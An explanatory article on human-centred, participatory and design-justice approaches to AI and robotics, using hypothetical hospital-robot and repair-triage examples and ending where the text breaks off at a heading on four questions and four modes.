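# Human-centred design and design justice in AI and robotics

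## Who designs an AI system or robot, and whom it affects

Human-centred design, participatory design and design justice are three approaches to who should shape a technology. In human-centred design, designers base a system on what they know about its users, their tasks and their surroundings, then test and revise it with those users. In participatory design, the people a system will affect share in the decisions about it. Advocates of design justice ask how design distributes benefits and burdens, and want marginalised communities to lead the work and own it.

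Researchers and companies apply all three to robots and to artificial intelligence (AI). As the phrase "human-centred AI" spread, Mihalcea, Andalibi and colleagues (2025), in *Which Humans?*, asked which humans it refers to and considered two answers: the people who develop AI systems and the people those systems affect. For most systems, these are different people.

### The people around one robot

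Suppose a hospital wants a robot to carry blood samples and medicines between its wards and its laboratory. HCA Florida JFK Hospital already uses robots to carry specimens, medications and equipment, according to PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* (2026). The same article reports that one supplier expects $200,000 to $400,000 a year from each hospital that runs its delivery robot, Moxi.

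The buyer is the hospital's management. The users are mainly nurses, who load the drawers and send the robot off. ISO, the international standards body, defines users to include anyone who operates a system, uses its output or supports it, so the laboratory technician who unpacks the samples and the mechanic are also users.

Buyers and users can want different things from the same machine. *Using vs. Purchasing Industrial Robots* (Hostettler, 2024) interviewed 14 people who bought or worked beside robots at two Swiss metal-cutting firms, and found that buyers and users focused on different things. Hostettler gives hypothetical examples: a finance chief might choose the cheapest robot to earn a bonus, while a worker who fears losing their job might criticise the robot. A survey of nurses offers indirect evidence that users feel left out of buying decisions. The publisher Elsevier surveyed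 692 nurses, and 41% said their organisations' decisions do not reflect their views enough, though the question was about decisions in general (Axios, *Nurse AI adoption lags behind doctors*, 2026).

A robot also affects people who never use it, such as a patient on crutches who meets it in a corridor, a cleaner who has to keep moving a cart out of its way, or a visitor who finds it blocking the lift. Researchers call them "incidentally copresent persons", but studies of human-robot interaction still concentrate on active users, according to *How Do People Accept Robot in Public Space?* (2026). These people can be missed even in careful lists of stakeholders. Riek (2017), in *Healthcare Robotics*, sorted the people with an interest in hospital robots into nine groups. Cleaners form one group, as staff who might operate a disinfecting robot, but visitors are mentioned only as people for whom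 an administrator might buy a robot.

"Affected people" here means everyone whose life a system changes, whether or not they use it. For a hospital robot, this includes nurses, patients, cleaners and visitors. "Stakeholder" is a broader term for any person or organisation with a right, share, claim or interest in the system, including the hospital's management and the robot company. A company that spoke only to its customer can therefore report that it consulted stakeholders.

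### The decisions, and who takes them

*The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues, 2025) divides the development of an AI system into nine stages, from asking whether the system is worth having to monitoring it in use. Making a robot also involves designing its body. Six decisions matter most for the hospital.

**Choosing the problem.** The people who will live with an AI system or robot seldom take part in the early decisions about what to build and why. For example, a hospital's managers might notice that nurses spend hours walking to the laboratory, and somebody might conclude that the remedy is a robot rather than two more porters or a pneumatic tube. Executives, product managers, lawyers and sales staff may all take part in decisions this early, according to *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025). For *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible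 AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) interviewed ten people who build AI commercially. Nearly all said that their own management, or the customer's, had set the system's objective, and none had worked it out together with users or affected non-users. Ready-made methods for doing so are also scarce. Among 226 published tools for responsible AI, Kuehnert and colleagues found only one that both involves affected communities in asking whether a system is worth building and comes with some evidence that the tool's makers had tried it out.

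**Collecting training data.** The robot recognises people with a model, a program that developers train on labelled images. The developers normally decide where to film, whom to film and which labels to use. For *Deep Detection of People and their Mobility Aids for a Hospital Robot*, Vasquez, Kollmitz and colleagues (2017) collected more than 17,000 images in a university engineering faculty and a hospital. They sorted people into five types: pedestrians, people with crutches, people with walkers, people in wheelchairs, and people in wheelchairs with someone pushing. The work was unusually careful, but some of its choices still left people out. For example, there was no separate label for children, and the basic template for finding a pedestrian was 1.75 metres tall. It is unknown whether these choices affected how well this robot detected children, but earlier studies reviewed in *Fairness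 in Autonomous Driving* (2024) found that older pedestrian detectors missed children more often than adults.

**Setting what the model optimises.** Developers have to turn "deliver quickly and safely" into a number that the software can make as small as possible. A simple version would be:

cost of a trip = seconds of delay + *w* × number of close passes

A close pass is when the robot comes within about half a metre of somebody. The weight *w* is the number of seconds of delay the robot will accept to avoid one close pass. If *w* is 10, the robot will pass close to a patient whenever that saves more than ten seconds. If *w* is 100, it will stay behind a slow walker for over a minute and a half, and the blood samples will arrive late. A low *w* suits the laboratory and the buyer but is worse for the patient on crutches. An engineer usually picks *w*, within the targets management has set.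 Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* that such choices involve trade-offs between values such as safety and cost, and that the public should have a say in them. They write that a small number of people currently tend to make the consequential choices centrally.

**Designing the body and the interface.** Product managers and designers decide the robot's height, screen and voice, and how it signals a turn. The company has a commercial reason to listen to nurses, since a drawer they cannot open with one hand could lose it the contract. It has less reason to consider everyone else in the corridor. *Evaluating Nursing Work Systems and Identifying Barriers for Robotic Technology Integration* (2026), based on 53 hours of observing nursing staff at one American hospital, recorded how much patients differ in age, size, physical ability,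 cognition and language. A spoken "please step aside" works only for people who understand English and can move out of the way. In *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024), nine people with mobility disabilities doubted that pavement robots could find a way around them. Several said they would feel reassured if the robot showed that it had recognised their disability.

**Testing.** Engineers at the robot company run the first tests, and the hospital may then run a pilot. In a survey of 130 practitioners, Kallina and colleagues found that companies involved outsiders mainly through prototype trials (42%) and usability tests (41%). By this stage the purpose and main features are fixed, so a nurse can get a button moved but is unlikely to get the project reconsidered.

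When the robot is deployed, the hospital's management and the supplier choose the floors, the hours and the rules, including who may switch it off. These choices can matter as much as the engineering. The review *Assistive robotic systems in nursing care* summarises a 2008 study in which Mutlu and Forlizzi followed a delivery robot in a hospital's obstetrics unit and acute medical ward. Staff in the two units received it differently, and those on the medical ward barely tolerated it because it kept interrupting their work.

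Across the six decisions, people outside the company and the management have the most influence where the fewest choices remain open. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) describes the same pattern in projects meant to be participatory, where organisers often consult people in a single phase while experts keep control of defining the problem and of deployment. People who do not use the system have the least influence. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, 32% of practitioners said their system affected non-users, but only 11% had involved any. The sample came mostly from an online pool of research participants, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the gap is wide.

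### Inclusive outcomes and inclusive processes

People in this debate use the word "inclusive" in two senses without keeping them separate. An inclusive outcome is a system that works about as well for groups usually left out as it does for everyone else. An inclusive process is one in which those groups take part in the design.

The hospital could get a robot that works for every group even if nobody asked a disabled person what it should do. Its supplier might train the robot on many images of wheelchairs and walkers, test it on each group separately and refuse to ship it until it passed for all of them. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2026), in *PMMA*, filmed volunteers with wheelchairs, canes and walkers so that developers could train and test detectors on the images. Appearing in such a dataset doesn't give people a say over the robots that developers later build with it.

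A company can also involve users in design without producing a system that works for them. Suppose the company runs six workshops in which wheelchair users choose the robot's voice and the colour of its lights, but it had finished the model months earlier, and the model still fails to detect them.

*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two motives for participation. The instrumental motive is that participation should lead to better results, and the normative motive is that including the people a technology may affect is the right thing to do. Evidence that workshops leave error rates unchanged would weaken the instrumental case for participation but not the normative one, which does not depend on results.

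### How a good average hides a bad result

Testers can at least measure outcomes. In a hypothetical test, they record 10,000 encounters between the robot and people in the hospital's corridors, and count how often the robot fails to detect the person. The person walks unaided in 9,500 encounters and uses a wheelchair, a walker or crutches in the other 500. The company then updates the software and repeats the test.

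| Group | Encounters | Missed, first version | Missed, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking unaided | 9,500 | 95 (1%) | 38 (0.4%) |
| Using a mobility aid | 500 | 100 (20%) | 120 (24%) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 195 (1.95%) | 158 (1.58%) |

The first version detects 98% of people but misses one in five of those least able to move out of the way. The overall miss rate is only 1.95% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 20%) because it weights each group by its size. The update misses even more of the small group, yet the average improves, so a company that tracked only the average would count it as progress. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) makes the general point that overall scores often obscure differences between groups, and that evaluators need to break them down.

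Real detectors do vary this much. When Vasquez and colleagues tested their hospital detector, its average score across the five types of people was about 65 out of 100. For the best-detected type it was 89.6, and for the worst 39.5. (The score is average precision, which rises as a detector finds more of the people in a category and raises fewer false alarms. It is not an error rate.)

Splitting the results requires choosing which groups to compare. The 500 people with mobility aids might include 400 who used walkers or crutches, of whom the first version missed 40, and 100 who used wheelchairs, of whom it missed 60. The 20% in the table would then be an average that hides the difference between 10% and 60%. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) found a similar problem in a medical model that looks for enlarged hearts. Among groups defined by recorded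 information, Black patients showed the largest disparity, with accuracy 3 percentage points below average. Among groups that the researchers discovered in the data, the largest accuracy gap was 26 points. Testers also need to deliberately recruit people from small groups, because in a test with only 20 wheelchair users, a single miss changes their error rate by 5 points.

Equal rates are not quite the goal either, because the company could achieve them by making its robot miss 20% of everybody. Groups also differ in their circumstances. Wheelchair users, for example, might meet the robot mostly at lift doors, where it has trouble seeing anyone. A fair comparison would then look only at lift doors, and the gap might shrink. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) points out that even a model that does as well as possible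 for every group will generally not score the same on each. A gap is a reason to investigate, and somebody has to judge whether the explanation for it is good enough.

### Where the three approaches part

Suppose the hospital receives the table. A human-centred designer would include wheelchair users in the next round of tests and revise the robot until it worked for them. A participatory designer would also want patients, cleaners and nurses to help set *w* and the robot's routes. Their influence could range from being consulted to owning the project. An advocate of design justice would ask why disabled patients had not led the project from the start, and whether they would have chosen a robot.

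The disagreement is partly about a factual question, whether working with affected people reliably lowers error rates for the groups designers usually leave out. If it does, a human-centred designer has good reason to share more decisions with affected people, even without caring who holds power. Otherwise, the case for sharing those decisions rests on fairness.

The approaches also differ on who should speak for the people affected. Most patients leave within days, long before a design project ends, so someone must represent them, and designers would get different answers from a nurse, a disability organisation and an invented patient profile. The three approaches differ most sharply on whether patients and cleaners should have the final say if they decide, after the workshops, that they do not want the robot in their corridors.

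## Human-centred design: fitting the system to its users

Before the Second World War, engineers mostly built a machine and then trained people to cope with it. After the war, designers began to fit machines to their operators. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, traces this change and a similar one in the 1980s, when human-centred design emerged in response to personal computers designed mainly for experts.

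Advocates of human-centred design argue that nobody can write down in advance everything that matters about how a nurse or a clerk works, and that people find it hard to say what they need from a machine that does not exist yet. Once people handle a rough version, they can point out what is wrong with it. Advocates therefore recommend that designers watch people at work, build a cheap prototype, let them try it, and change it before committing to anything expensive.

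Human-centred design also leaves the work of designing to the people paid to do it. A nurse who carries a tray in one hand needs a drawer she can open with the other. The designer should find this out, so that she does not have to join a committee to get one.

There are commercial and legal reasons too. The main international standard, ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2019), notes that usable products tend to sell better and need less support, and that employers and suppliers in most countries have a legal duty to protect users from risks to their health and safety. ISO gives no figures for these benefits, but even Don Norman, a design theorist who helped to found the approach and later attacked it, conceded in *Human-Centered Design Considered Harmful* (2005) that it improves usability, reduces errors and speeds up learning.

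### ISO 9241-210

ISO reviewed and confirmed the standard (ISO 9241-210:2019) in 2025, so the 2019 text is still current. European standards bodies adopted it unchanged, for example as SIST's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020) in Slovenia.

ISO defines human-centred design as an approach to developing systems that aims to make them more usable by focusing on how people use them and applying knowledge from ergonomics and usability research. Usability is the extent to which specified users can reach specified goals in a specified context with effectiveness, efficiency and satisfaction. Effectiveness is how accurately and completely users reach their goals. Efficiency is how much time, effort, money and material they use relative to the result. Satisfaction is how well their physical, cognitive and emotional responses to the system match their needs and expectations. A system's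 usability therefore depends on which users, goals and context the developer chooses to specify. For example, a delivery robot may suit a day nurse but be useless to a night porter.

The standard contains six principles:

- Designers work from an explicit understanding of users, tasks and environments.
- Users take part throughout design and development.
- Evaluation from the users' point of view drives the design and refines it.
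- The team works in repeated rounds.
- The design covers the whole user experience, including what people expect beforehand.
- The team combines skills and perspectives from several disciplines.

The second principle asks for users to be actively involved, but ISO counts helping to design, supplying data and evaluating proposals as involvement, so a company could follow the principle and still make every decision itself. ISO notes that when a supplier builds a system to order, the organisation buying it can influence the design directly, while the people who will work with it can help evaluate proposals. In the hospital, this would mean that management shapes the robot and nurses only comment on it.

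Human-centred design consists of four activities. The team first describes the context of use, which means the users, their goals and tasks, their resources and their surroundings. It then derives user requirements from this description. Next, it produces design solutions, which may begin as a sketch and end as a working interface. Finally, it evaluates them against the requirements through user tests, expert inspection and long-term monitoring. If the results are poor, the team can return to any of the earlier activities.

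To claim conformance, a company must satisfy every requirement in the standard. It can determine which recommendations apply to its project and explain why the others do not, using a checklist that ISO supplies. Conformance is a claim about how the company worked. The standard prescribes no particular design process and does not cover methods, health or safety in detail. It sets no minimum number of test users and no pass mark for usability. A developer could therefore conform and still release a tool that many people find hard to use, if its own requirements were low enough.

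### Two rounds with an invented tool

A housing association that receives 300 repair requests a day might want an AI tool to sort them. A model would label each message as emergency, urgent or routine, and eight dispatchers would then decide whom to send where.

To describe the context of use, the designers spend a week beside the dispatchers. They learn that the phone interrupts every few minutes, and that everyone's goal is to get someone to a gas leak or a flood the same day. The resulting requirements are that dispatchers using the tool must catch at least as many emergencies as they do now, get through the messages faster, and be able to change a label in one step. The first version puts a coloured label and a percentage beside each message and moves the emergencies to the top.

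For the evaluation, each dispatcher works through 50 old messages, ten of which were real emergencies, so the group has 80 chances in total to catch one. The designers then revise the tool and test it again with fresh messages.

| | Without the tool | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies caught, out of 80 | 72 (90%) | 60 (75%) | 76 (95%) |
| Average time for 50 messages | 50 minutes | 30 minutes | 38 minutes |
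| Dispatchers who would keep using it | n/a | 7 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

The first version is fast and popular, but it makes the service more dangerous. Recordings of the test show that dispatchers read the top of the list closely and skim anything labelled routine, so they miss emergencies that the model has mislabelled. No dispatcher complained, because they did not know what they had missed.

In the second round, the team adds the habit of skimming to its description of the context of use, along with a new requirement that dispatchers should notice emergencies labelled as routine. To meet it, the team removes the percentages. The tool now highlights words such as "smell" and "ceiling", and puts messages the model cannot clearly classify into a separate pile for somebody to read in full. Dispatchers catch more emergencies than they did unaided and still save time, although one fewer of them likes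 the tool. The figures are rough because only eight people took part, and the designers would want a larger test before relying on them.

### How AI strains the method

Developers of ordinary software write its rules, so a paper sketch can show a tester most of what the product will do. A model's behaviour comes from its training data, so a sketch of the repair tool would show where the label goes but not which messages get the wrong label, and wrong labels were the whole problem in the first round. Designers often need a trained model before they can learn much from users, and by then the company has paid for the data and the training.

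Errors in AI systems are also harder to foresee and notice. Zhao and Xu (2025), in *Human-AI Interaction Design Standards*, compare a web form that rejects an invalid email address with a face-recognition system that misidentifies someone because of poor lighting or biased training data. The person filling in the form sees the mistake and corrects it, but the person using the face-recognition system may never find out.

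Rare errors easily slip through a test of normal size. Say the model labels a gas leak as routine whenever a tenant mentions rotten eggs without mentioning gas, and one message in 500 is like this. The chance that a test with *n* different messages contains at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 1/500)ⁿ

With the 50 messages in the example, the designers would have about a 10% chance of seeing the error at least once. They would need about 1,500 messages to raise that chance to 95%. In service, at 300 messages a day, the error would happen about four times a week.

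The model may also change after release. If the company retrains it on the dispatchers' corrections, or a supplier replaces it, the old test results no longer describe the tool in use. Amershi, Weld and colleagues (2019) point out in *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* that such changes break the old interface design rule that a system should behave consistently. For example, an autocomplete feature may suggest different words for the same text after an update.

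The cycle can accommodate some of this, because ISO treats its activities as applicable at any stage of development and includes long-term monitoring, so a team can keep testing after release. The ISO standards give less guidance on what to do about AI in particular. *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), ISO's companion standard on interaction principles, expressly leaves out the specifics of AI features. ISO also published a technical report on robots and autonomous systems in 2020, but as Zhao and Xu describe it, the report identifies where ethical issues arise and why they matter.

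### High automation with high control

Human-centred AI applies human-centred design to systems that learn and act with some independence. In 2020 the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman made its best-known argument, that human control and automation should be treated as two separate scales. A system can be high on both, and he thought designers should usually aim for that. Engineers had often ranked systems on a single scale from full human control to full automation, so more automation always meant less control.

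One of Shneiderman's examples is a phone camera. It sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, but the photographer can preview the picture and tap the screen to change the focus. Another is pain relief after surgery. A plain drip delivers a fixed dose, with little automation or control. A pump with a trigger lets the patient request more, and locks for several minutes after each dose to prevent an overdose. Shneiderman's preferred pump would also use sensors and machine learning to choose safe doses, give patients information about the limits, and let hospital staff monitor hundreds of pumps from a control centre.

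He allowed for exceptions. An airbag has to inflate too fast for anyone to approve it, and a pianist wants to play without help. He also warned against excessive automation, as in the Boeing 737 MAX, where flight-control software depended on a single sensor and was missing from the manual. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) uses his two scales to flag the same danger in fully autonomous trading algorithms, which could destabilise a market before any trader could react.

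Cameras and lifts are good evidence that control and automation can go together, but it is less clear how a designer can tell whether a new system has achieved both. Shneiderman acknowledged that the field still needed objective measures of control and autonomy, and that people struggle to stay vigilant when they seldom have to act. The first version of the repair tool had this problem. Dispatchers could overrule any label, which looks like a high degree of control, but they still missed a quarter of the emergencies.

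### Microsoft's 18 guidelines

Amershi and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, wanted rules that a designer could check by looking at a product. Two of their 18 guidelines apply when somebody first meets a system, including one to make clear how often it may make mistakes. Four apply during use, including one to time interruptions to suit what the person is doing. Five apply when the system is wrong. For instance, it should be easy to dismiss or correct, and the user should be able to find out why it acted as it did. The other seven apply over time, and include adapting cautiously and notifying users of changes.

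The team started with 168 recommendations from industry, public articles and research. It discarded some, such as "build trust", as too vague to design for directly, and merged the rest into 20. Eleven team members tried these on 13 products and features, after which the team cut the list to 18. Then 49 practitioners, recruited through mailing lists at a large software company, looked for examples in 20 popular products, such as music recommenders and voice assistants. They found 313 cases in which a product followed a guideline and 277 in which it broke one. Violations were especially common for the guideline about explaining the system's behaviour. The team then reworded nine guidelines and showed both versions to 11 experts, who preferred the new wording for eight of them.

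This work established that designers could understand the guidelines and find a use for them. Later experiments tested whether people prefer products that follow them. *Measuring User Experience Inclusivity in Human-AI Interaction via Five User Problem-Solving Styles* (2021) reports 18 experiments, one for each guideline, with 1,043 participants. Participants read about one product that followed the guideline and one that violated it. In the 16 successful experiments, they generally rated the product that followed the guideline as more useful. Because participants judged short descriptions, the experiments leave open whether people make fewer mistakes with real products that follow the guidelines.

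*A Comparative Analysis of Industry Human-AI Interaction Guidelines* (2020) compared guidelines from Microsoft, Google and Apple, and found that only Microsoft had explained how it developed and evaluated its own. Microsoft still offers them on its *Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* page, along with a workbook for planning an AI product.

The guidelines mostly concern the interface. Amershi and colleagues left out advice such as being especially conservative at the beginning, because developers have to apply it when they build the model. They also conceded that a system could follow their guidelines on social norms and bias and still seriously affect people's livelihoods. In the housing association, the guidelines would help a dispatcher correct a label, but they offer little to a tenant whose leak was mislabelled.

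### Guidance from 2025 and 2026

Some newer guidance concerns who is in charge. Xu describes AI systems that can start actions on their own, and a dispute over whether people should treat them as tools or teammates. Critics such as Shneiderman worry that calling AI a teammate will weaken human oversight. Xu proposes treating the person and the AI as a joint system whose performance depends on how well the two work together, with the person leading and keeping ultimate authority.

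Zhao and Xu say that an assistant that schedules meetings, for example, should point out a conflict and suggest alternatives but leave the decision to the user. Systems should also ask people to confirm critical actions. This partly revives an older concern. The contents list of the current standard's predecessor (ISO, 1999) has a heading on dividing functions appropriately between users and technology, which is not among the six current principles.

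Final authority is easier to state as a principle than to test. A dispatcher may have final authority over 300 labels a day but have time to think about only 40. A useful requirement would specify what share of the wrong labels dispatchers must catch under normal pressure. Zhao and Xu also list trust, fairness and transparency as guiding principles, which are close to the advice that Microsoft's team rejected as too vague.

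### Inclusive, universal and value sensitive design

Three related approaches share many of human-centred design's methods but have different aims. Ronald Mace, an architect who used a wheelchair, coined the term "universal design" in 1980 for designs that everyone can use without adaptation, such as a step-free entrance. Inclusive designers look for people whom a product excludes, and accept that different groups may need different solutions. Value sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed from the 1990s, starts from values such as privacy and autonomy. Its practitioners also study "indirect stakeholders", people affected by a system they do not use.

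The housing association would get different advice from each approach. A universal designer would look for one way to report repairs that every tenant can use. An inclusive designer might add a phone line, a form in plain language and a video service for tenants who use sign language, perhaps using methods that researchers have tested for finding features that exclude people. Someone practising value sensitive design would ask what tenants' privacy requires before anyone trains a model on their messages.

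A human-centred designer asks whether the specified users can do what they need to with the tool. ISO counts accessibility among the benefits of human-centred design, so in practice the approach overlaps heavily with inclusive and universal design. The developer still decides how broad a group of users to design for.

### Norman's objection

Norman's essay attacks human-centred design on the grounds that it can make products worse. He pointed out that people all over the world drive cars, play violins and live by the clock, though nobody developed these things through systematic studies of users. People adapted to the tools, which he thought succeeded because they fitted an activity. He therefore proposed "activity-centred design", in which designers study the activity and the technology as closely as the person. Tailoring a product to one group can make it worse for others, and people outgrow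 a design made for beginners.

Norman complained most about listening to users too much, because companies that add whatever their customers request end up with software that gets more confusing with each version. Southwest Airlines had prospered while ignoring its passengers' two most common complaints, that it didn't reserve seats or transfer baggage to other airlines. He thought human-centred design leads to good products, but great ones need someone with a clear vision who is prepared to overrule users.

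Much of this criticism counts against bad practice more than against human-centred design itself. ISO includes goals and tasks in the context of use, and designers can test a design with people without doing everything they ask. In the repair example, a team that gave dispatchers what they liked would have kept the dangerous first version. *Human-Centered Design 99% bad*, a mailing-list reply written soon after Norman's essay appeared, similarly argued that his examples showed poor execution.

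The car is also an awkward model for a new AI system. Its controls became standard only after manufacturers had tried tillers, rods and other arrangements on real drivers. A tool that sorts reports of gas leaks should not have to improve by trying out designs on real users. The airline example is dated too, since Southwest announced in 2024 that it would start assigning seats.

Norman later described his position as a change of emphasis. In a follow-up note, *HCD harmful?*, he complained that designers were analysing single screens and inventing user profiles when they should have been studying whole activities. He advised them to work out in detail what a person might do when things go wrong. This advice suits AI well because its errors often surprise people.

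His doubts about knowing the user have also become more urgent. In the essay, he asks how designers can know their users when almost anyone in the world might use the product. A general-purpose chatbot is such a product. Its developer cannot specify every user, goal and context in the way ISO's definition of usability requires, and can only test some important uses. Norman has since broadened his aim, and when Heuer (2024) interviewed him for *Don Norman on humanity-centered design*, he was urging designers to work on humanity's most pressing problems.

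### Which humans?

Mihalcea and colleagues support human-centred AI, and they ask which humans it serves because they want designers to practise it properly. One of their examples is HealthCare.gov, the American health insurance website, which launched in 2013 with confusing navigation and unexplained insurance terms. They think studies with a diverse group of applicants could have caught these problems. Software that informs decisions about child welfare is a harder case, because caseworkers use it but foster children and their families are affected by the decisions. Mihalcea and colleagues want designers to involve all of these people and to start from the problem, so the solution may not involve AI.

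ISO chose the term "human-centred" over "user-centred" to emphasise effects on people other than users, and its standard tells designers to identify every relevant group that a system can affect, directly or indirectly. However, the note explaining this choice admits that people often use the two terms as synonyms. The standard's definitions encourage this, because they define usability in terms of users reaching their goals. A draft of another ISO standard, on describing the context of use, even describes human-centred design as an approach that "focuses specifically on making systems usable".

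In the repair example, tenants appear only through their old messages. The test counted the emergencies that dispatchers caught, but it missed tenants who could not describe leaks in writing or had given up reporting them. The designers could correct this within the same method by interviewing tenants, testing messages in several languages and limiting how long anyone waits for a plumber.

Before designers can accommodate the people a system leaves out, someone has to notice who they are. When Amershi and colleagues asked practitioners to look for social bias in navigation apps, one thought the question did not apply, while another noticed that an app assumed its users were healthy enough to walk at a standard speed. The team concluded that a diverse set of evaluators may be necessary. Advocates of design justice go further, arguing that centring existing users repeats past exclusion.

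Knowing everyone's needs also does not resolve conflicts between them. Tenants might want a person to read every message, while management bought the tool to avoid paying someone to do that. A human-centred designer can report both positions accurately, estimate the cost of each and test a compromise, but management can then choose whichever option it prefers without breaching the standard.

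## Participatory design: sharing decisions with the people affected

In participatory design, people share in decisions about the systems that will affect them. It began in Scandinavia, where trade unions started to negotiate over technology in the 1960s and 1970s, much as they negotiated over wages.

### Bargaining over technology

In the 1960s, Norway's union and employers' federations jointly ran the Norwegian Industrial Democracy Project to give workers more influence. The employers wanted greater efficiency and the unions wanted more power for workers (Bjerknes and Bratteteig, 1994, *User Participation*). One strand of the project brought choices about technology into collective bargaining (Costanza-Chock, 2020, *Design Justice*). Unions had good reason to want a say in these choices, because employers often used new machines to cut jobs or to replace skilled work with simpler tasks.

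A union has to understand computers before it can bargain over them. In 1971 the Iron and Metal Workers' Union, the largest in Norway, began a study with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard. Nygaard and Bergo (1975) reported in *The Trade Unions* that it was the country's first major research project run by a union without employers. The results included textbooks, training courses and technology agreements between unions and employers on how computers would be introduced in the workplace. Norway's Working Environment Act still has a section on participation, which teaching slides from the University of Oslo (2022) trace to these agreements.

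Swedish and Danish unions followed with similar projects, and in 1976 Sweden passed a law requiring employers to negotiate major changes at work. But unions found themselves bargaining over machines that vendors had designed for employers. According to a 1980 research programme quoted in *Designing Democracy* (Lundin, 2011), existing technology often left too little freedom to organise work as the unions wanted. The programme proposed that unions develop their own technology.

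### UTOPIA and mutual learning

The Nordic Graphic Workers' Union tried participatory design from 1981 in a project called UTOPIA, an acronym from the Scandinavian words for training, technology and product. The union's members included the typographers who set type and assembled newspaper pages. Employers hoped computers would let them give skilled work like this to unskilled staff, according to Göransdotter (2024).

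About fifteen people took part. The union set the aim of developing tools that would preserve skilled jobs and produce good newspapers, and later spread the results among its members. Computer scientists and social scientists from Stockholm and Aarhus explained what the coming technology could do and set up a laboratory. The typographers and other graphic workers showed the researchers how to make up a page and tried out each idea. Liber, a state-owned Swedish company, was to build and sell the system.

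The researchers began with formal descriptions of the future system, but these were too abstract to discuss with the graphic workers. From 1982 they used mock-ups instead. A cardboard box stood in for a laser printer, a piece of wood for a mouse, and projected slides for the screen. The graphic workers made up pages as though the equipment were real. They could show where a tool got in their way without putting their craft into words.

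Participatory designers call this exchange mutual learning. Designers learn how people do their work, and workers learn enough about the technology to want something specific from it. A human-centred designer might use the same cardboard box mainly to collect information for the design team, but in UTOPIA the workers learned too. In *Co-operative Design*, Bødker, Ehn and two other UTOPIA researchers later wrote that union members came to know the strengths and weaknesses of the new technology at least as well as their employers did.

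In 1983 the group published guidelines on what workers should require of new systems, and local unions used the guidelines in negotiations. About 50,000 union members received the final report.

UTOPIA failed as a product. Liber built a pilot system and tried it at several newspapers, but ran short of money before finishing a commercial version. The UTOPIA group had also designed a new way of dividing up the work, but management at the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet refused to adopt it and the journalists' union opposed it, according to Kraft and Bansler (1992) in *The Collective Resource Approach*. Bjerknes and Bratteteig write that nobody ever used the software, whereas Bødker and colleagues describe studying its image-processing part in real production at Aftonbladet.

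Lundin cites an observer who noted in 1990 that graphic workers in Sweden had kept their occupations far more often than graphic workers in English-speaking countries. UTOPIA may have helped a little, but Sweden also had strong unions and a law that made employers negotiate, so the comparison is weak evidence of the project's effect.

The union also used its influence to benefit its own members. Newspapers employed women to type in the journalists' text, and the new technology could have let these typists take over some of the graphic workers' tasks. Bjerknes and Bratteteig find little mention of this possibility in the work agreements the project approved. They conclude that UTOPIA supported one craft at the expense of women and unskilled men, so it did not give everyone in the workplace a voice.

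### How the politics faded

In the United States, participatory design often lost its concern with power at work. Costanza-Chock writes that, at worst, companies used it to extract product ideas from the public. In *A Design of Ones Own*, Greenbaum (1991) described the emerging American version as "home grown" and pragmatic. One likely reason for this change is that most American workers had no union to bargain for them. Kraft and Bansler report that about 15% of the American workforce belonged to a union in 1988, while nearly all private-sector workers in Denmark did.

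Another explanation, from Bødker and colleagues, is that participation is useful for learning as well as for democracy. A company can therefore adopt the mock-ups and workshops and get a better product without giving up any authority. Many such projects are called co-design, which usually lacks participatory design's explicit politics.

Participatory design became less political in Scandinavia as well. By 1992, Kraft and Bansler had noticed researchers there turning from industrial democracy to making design sessions more cooperative and enjoyable. Bødker and colleagues admitted in 2000 that they were no longer dissidents. In *Participatory Design that Matters* (2018), Bødker and Kyng, two veterans of UTOPIA, tried to reverse the trend by calling on researchers to act as activists and take on bigger issues.

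### Better systems, or a right to a say

As early as 1977, Scandinavian researchers gave both reasons for participation, better results and people's right to a say. The practical benefits they listed included better knowledge of the work and less resistance to change.

Evidence can settle many questions about the practical benefits of participation. A hospital could commission two versions of its delivery robot, one designed with workshops and one without, and compare how often each blocks a patient's way. But it would have to decide what counts as better. Delgado and colleagues point out that participation might make a system fit people's needs or bring its designers more profit and legitimacy, and that these aims can conflict.

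A right to a say does not depend on such results. Critics would have to dispute the principle, for instance by asking why a patient who stays two days should have as much say as a nurse who works there for twenty years.

The Scandinavian evidence on whether participation gives people the influence it promises is discouraging. Kraft and Bansler reviewed studies of the union-led strategy and concluded that it had not greatly changed daily practice in workplaces. Local unions seldom had enough time or knowledge to carry it out, and employees often joined after management had made the important decisions. Someone who believes in workplace democracy could accept these findings and conclude that workers need stronger rights.

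The two reasons also lead to different projects. Watching patients for a few hours might be the easiest way to learn what is wrong with a robot if the goal is to improve it. Respecting a right requires giving patients or their representatives some power over the outcome, even when the designers think they already know the answer.

### Arnstein's ladder

In 1969, Sherry Arnstein published a scale for measuring how much power participants have, in the form of a ladder with eight rungs. She was writing about American city planning, where officials often invited residents of poor neighbourhoods to take part in programmes that the officials still controlled.

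The bottom two rungs of Arnstein's ladder of participation are manipulation, where officials recruit residents to endorse a plan, and therapy, where they treat the residents' attitudes as the problem. Arnstein called both non-participation. The next three are informing, where officials tell residents what will happen; consultation, where they ask residents' opinions; and placation, where they give a few residents seats on a board that can outvote them. She classed these as tokenism, because residents may be heard but cannot make anyone act. Residents begin to hold power at partnership, where they negotiate and share decisions with officials. With delegated power, residents hold a majority or a veto, and with citizen control they run the programme.

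The ladder makes it harder to present a questionnaire as shared power, but assigning a long project to a single rung can misdescribe it. Residents might help define the problem, hear nothing while engineers build the system, and return to comment on a prototype. Costanza-Chock therefore suggests drawing participation as a line that rises and falls across the phases of design, and observes that communities keep control throughout in very few projects.

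### Four questions and four modes

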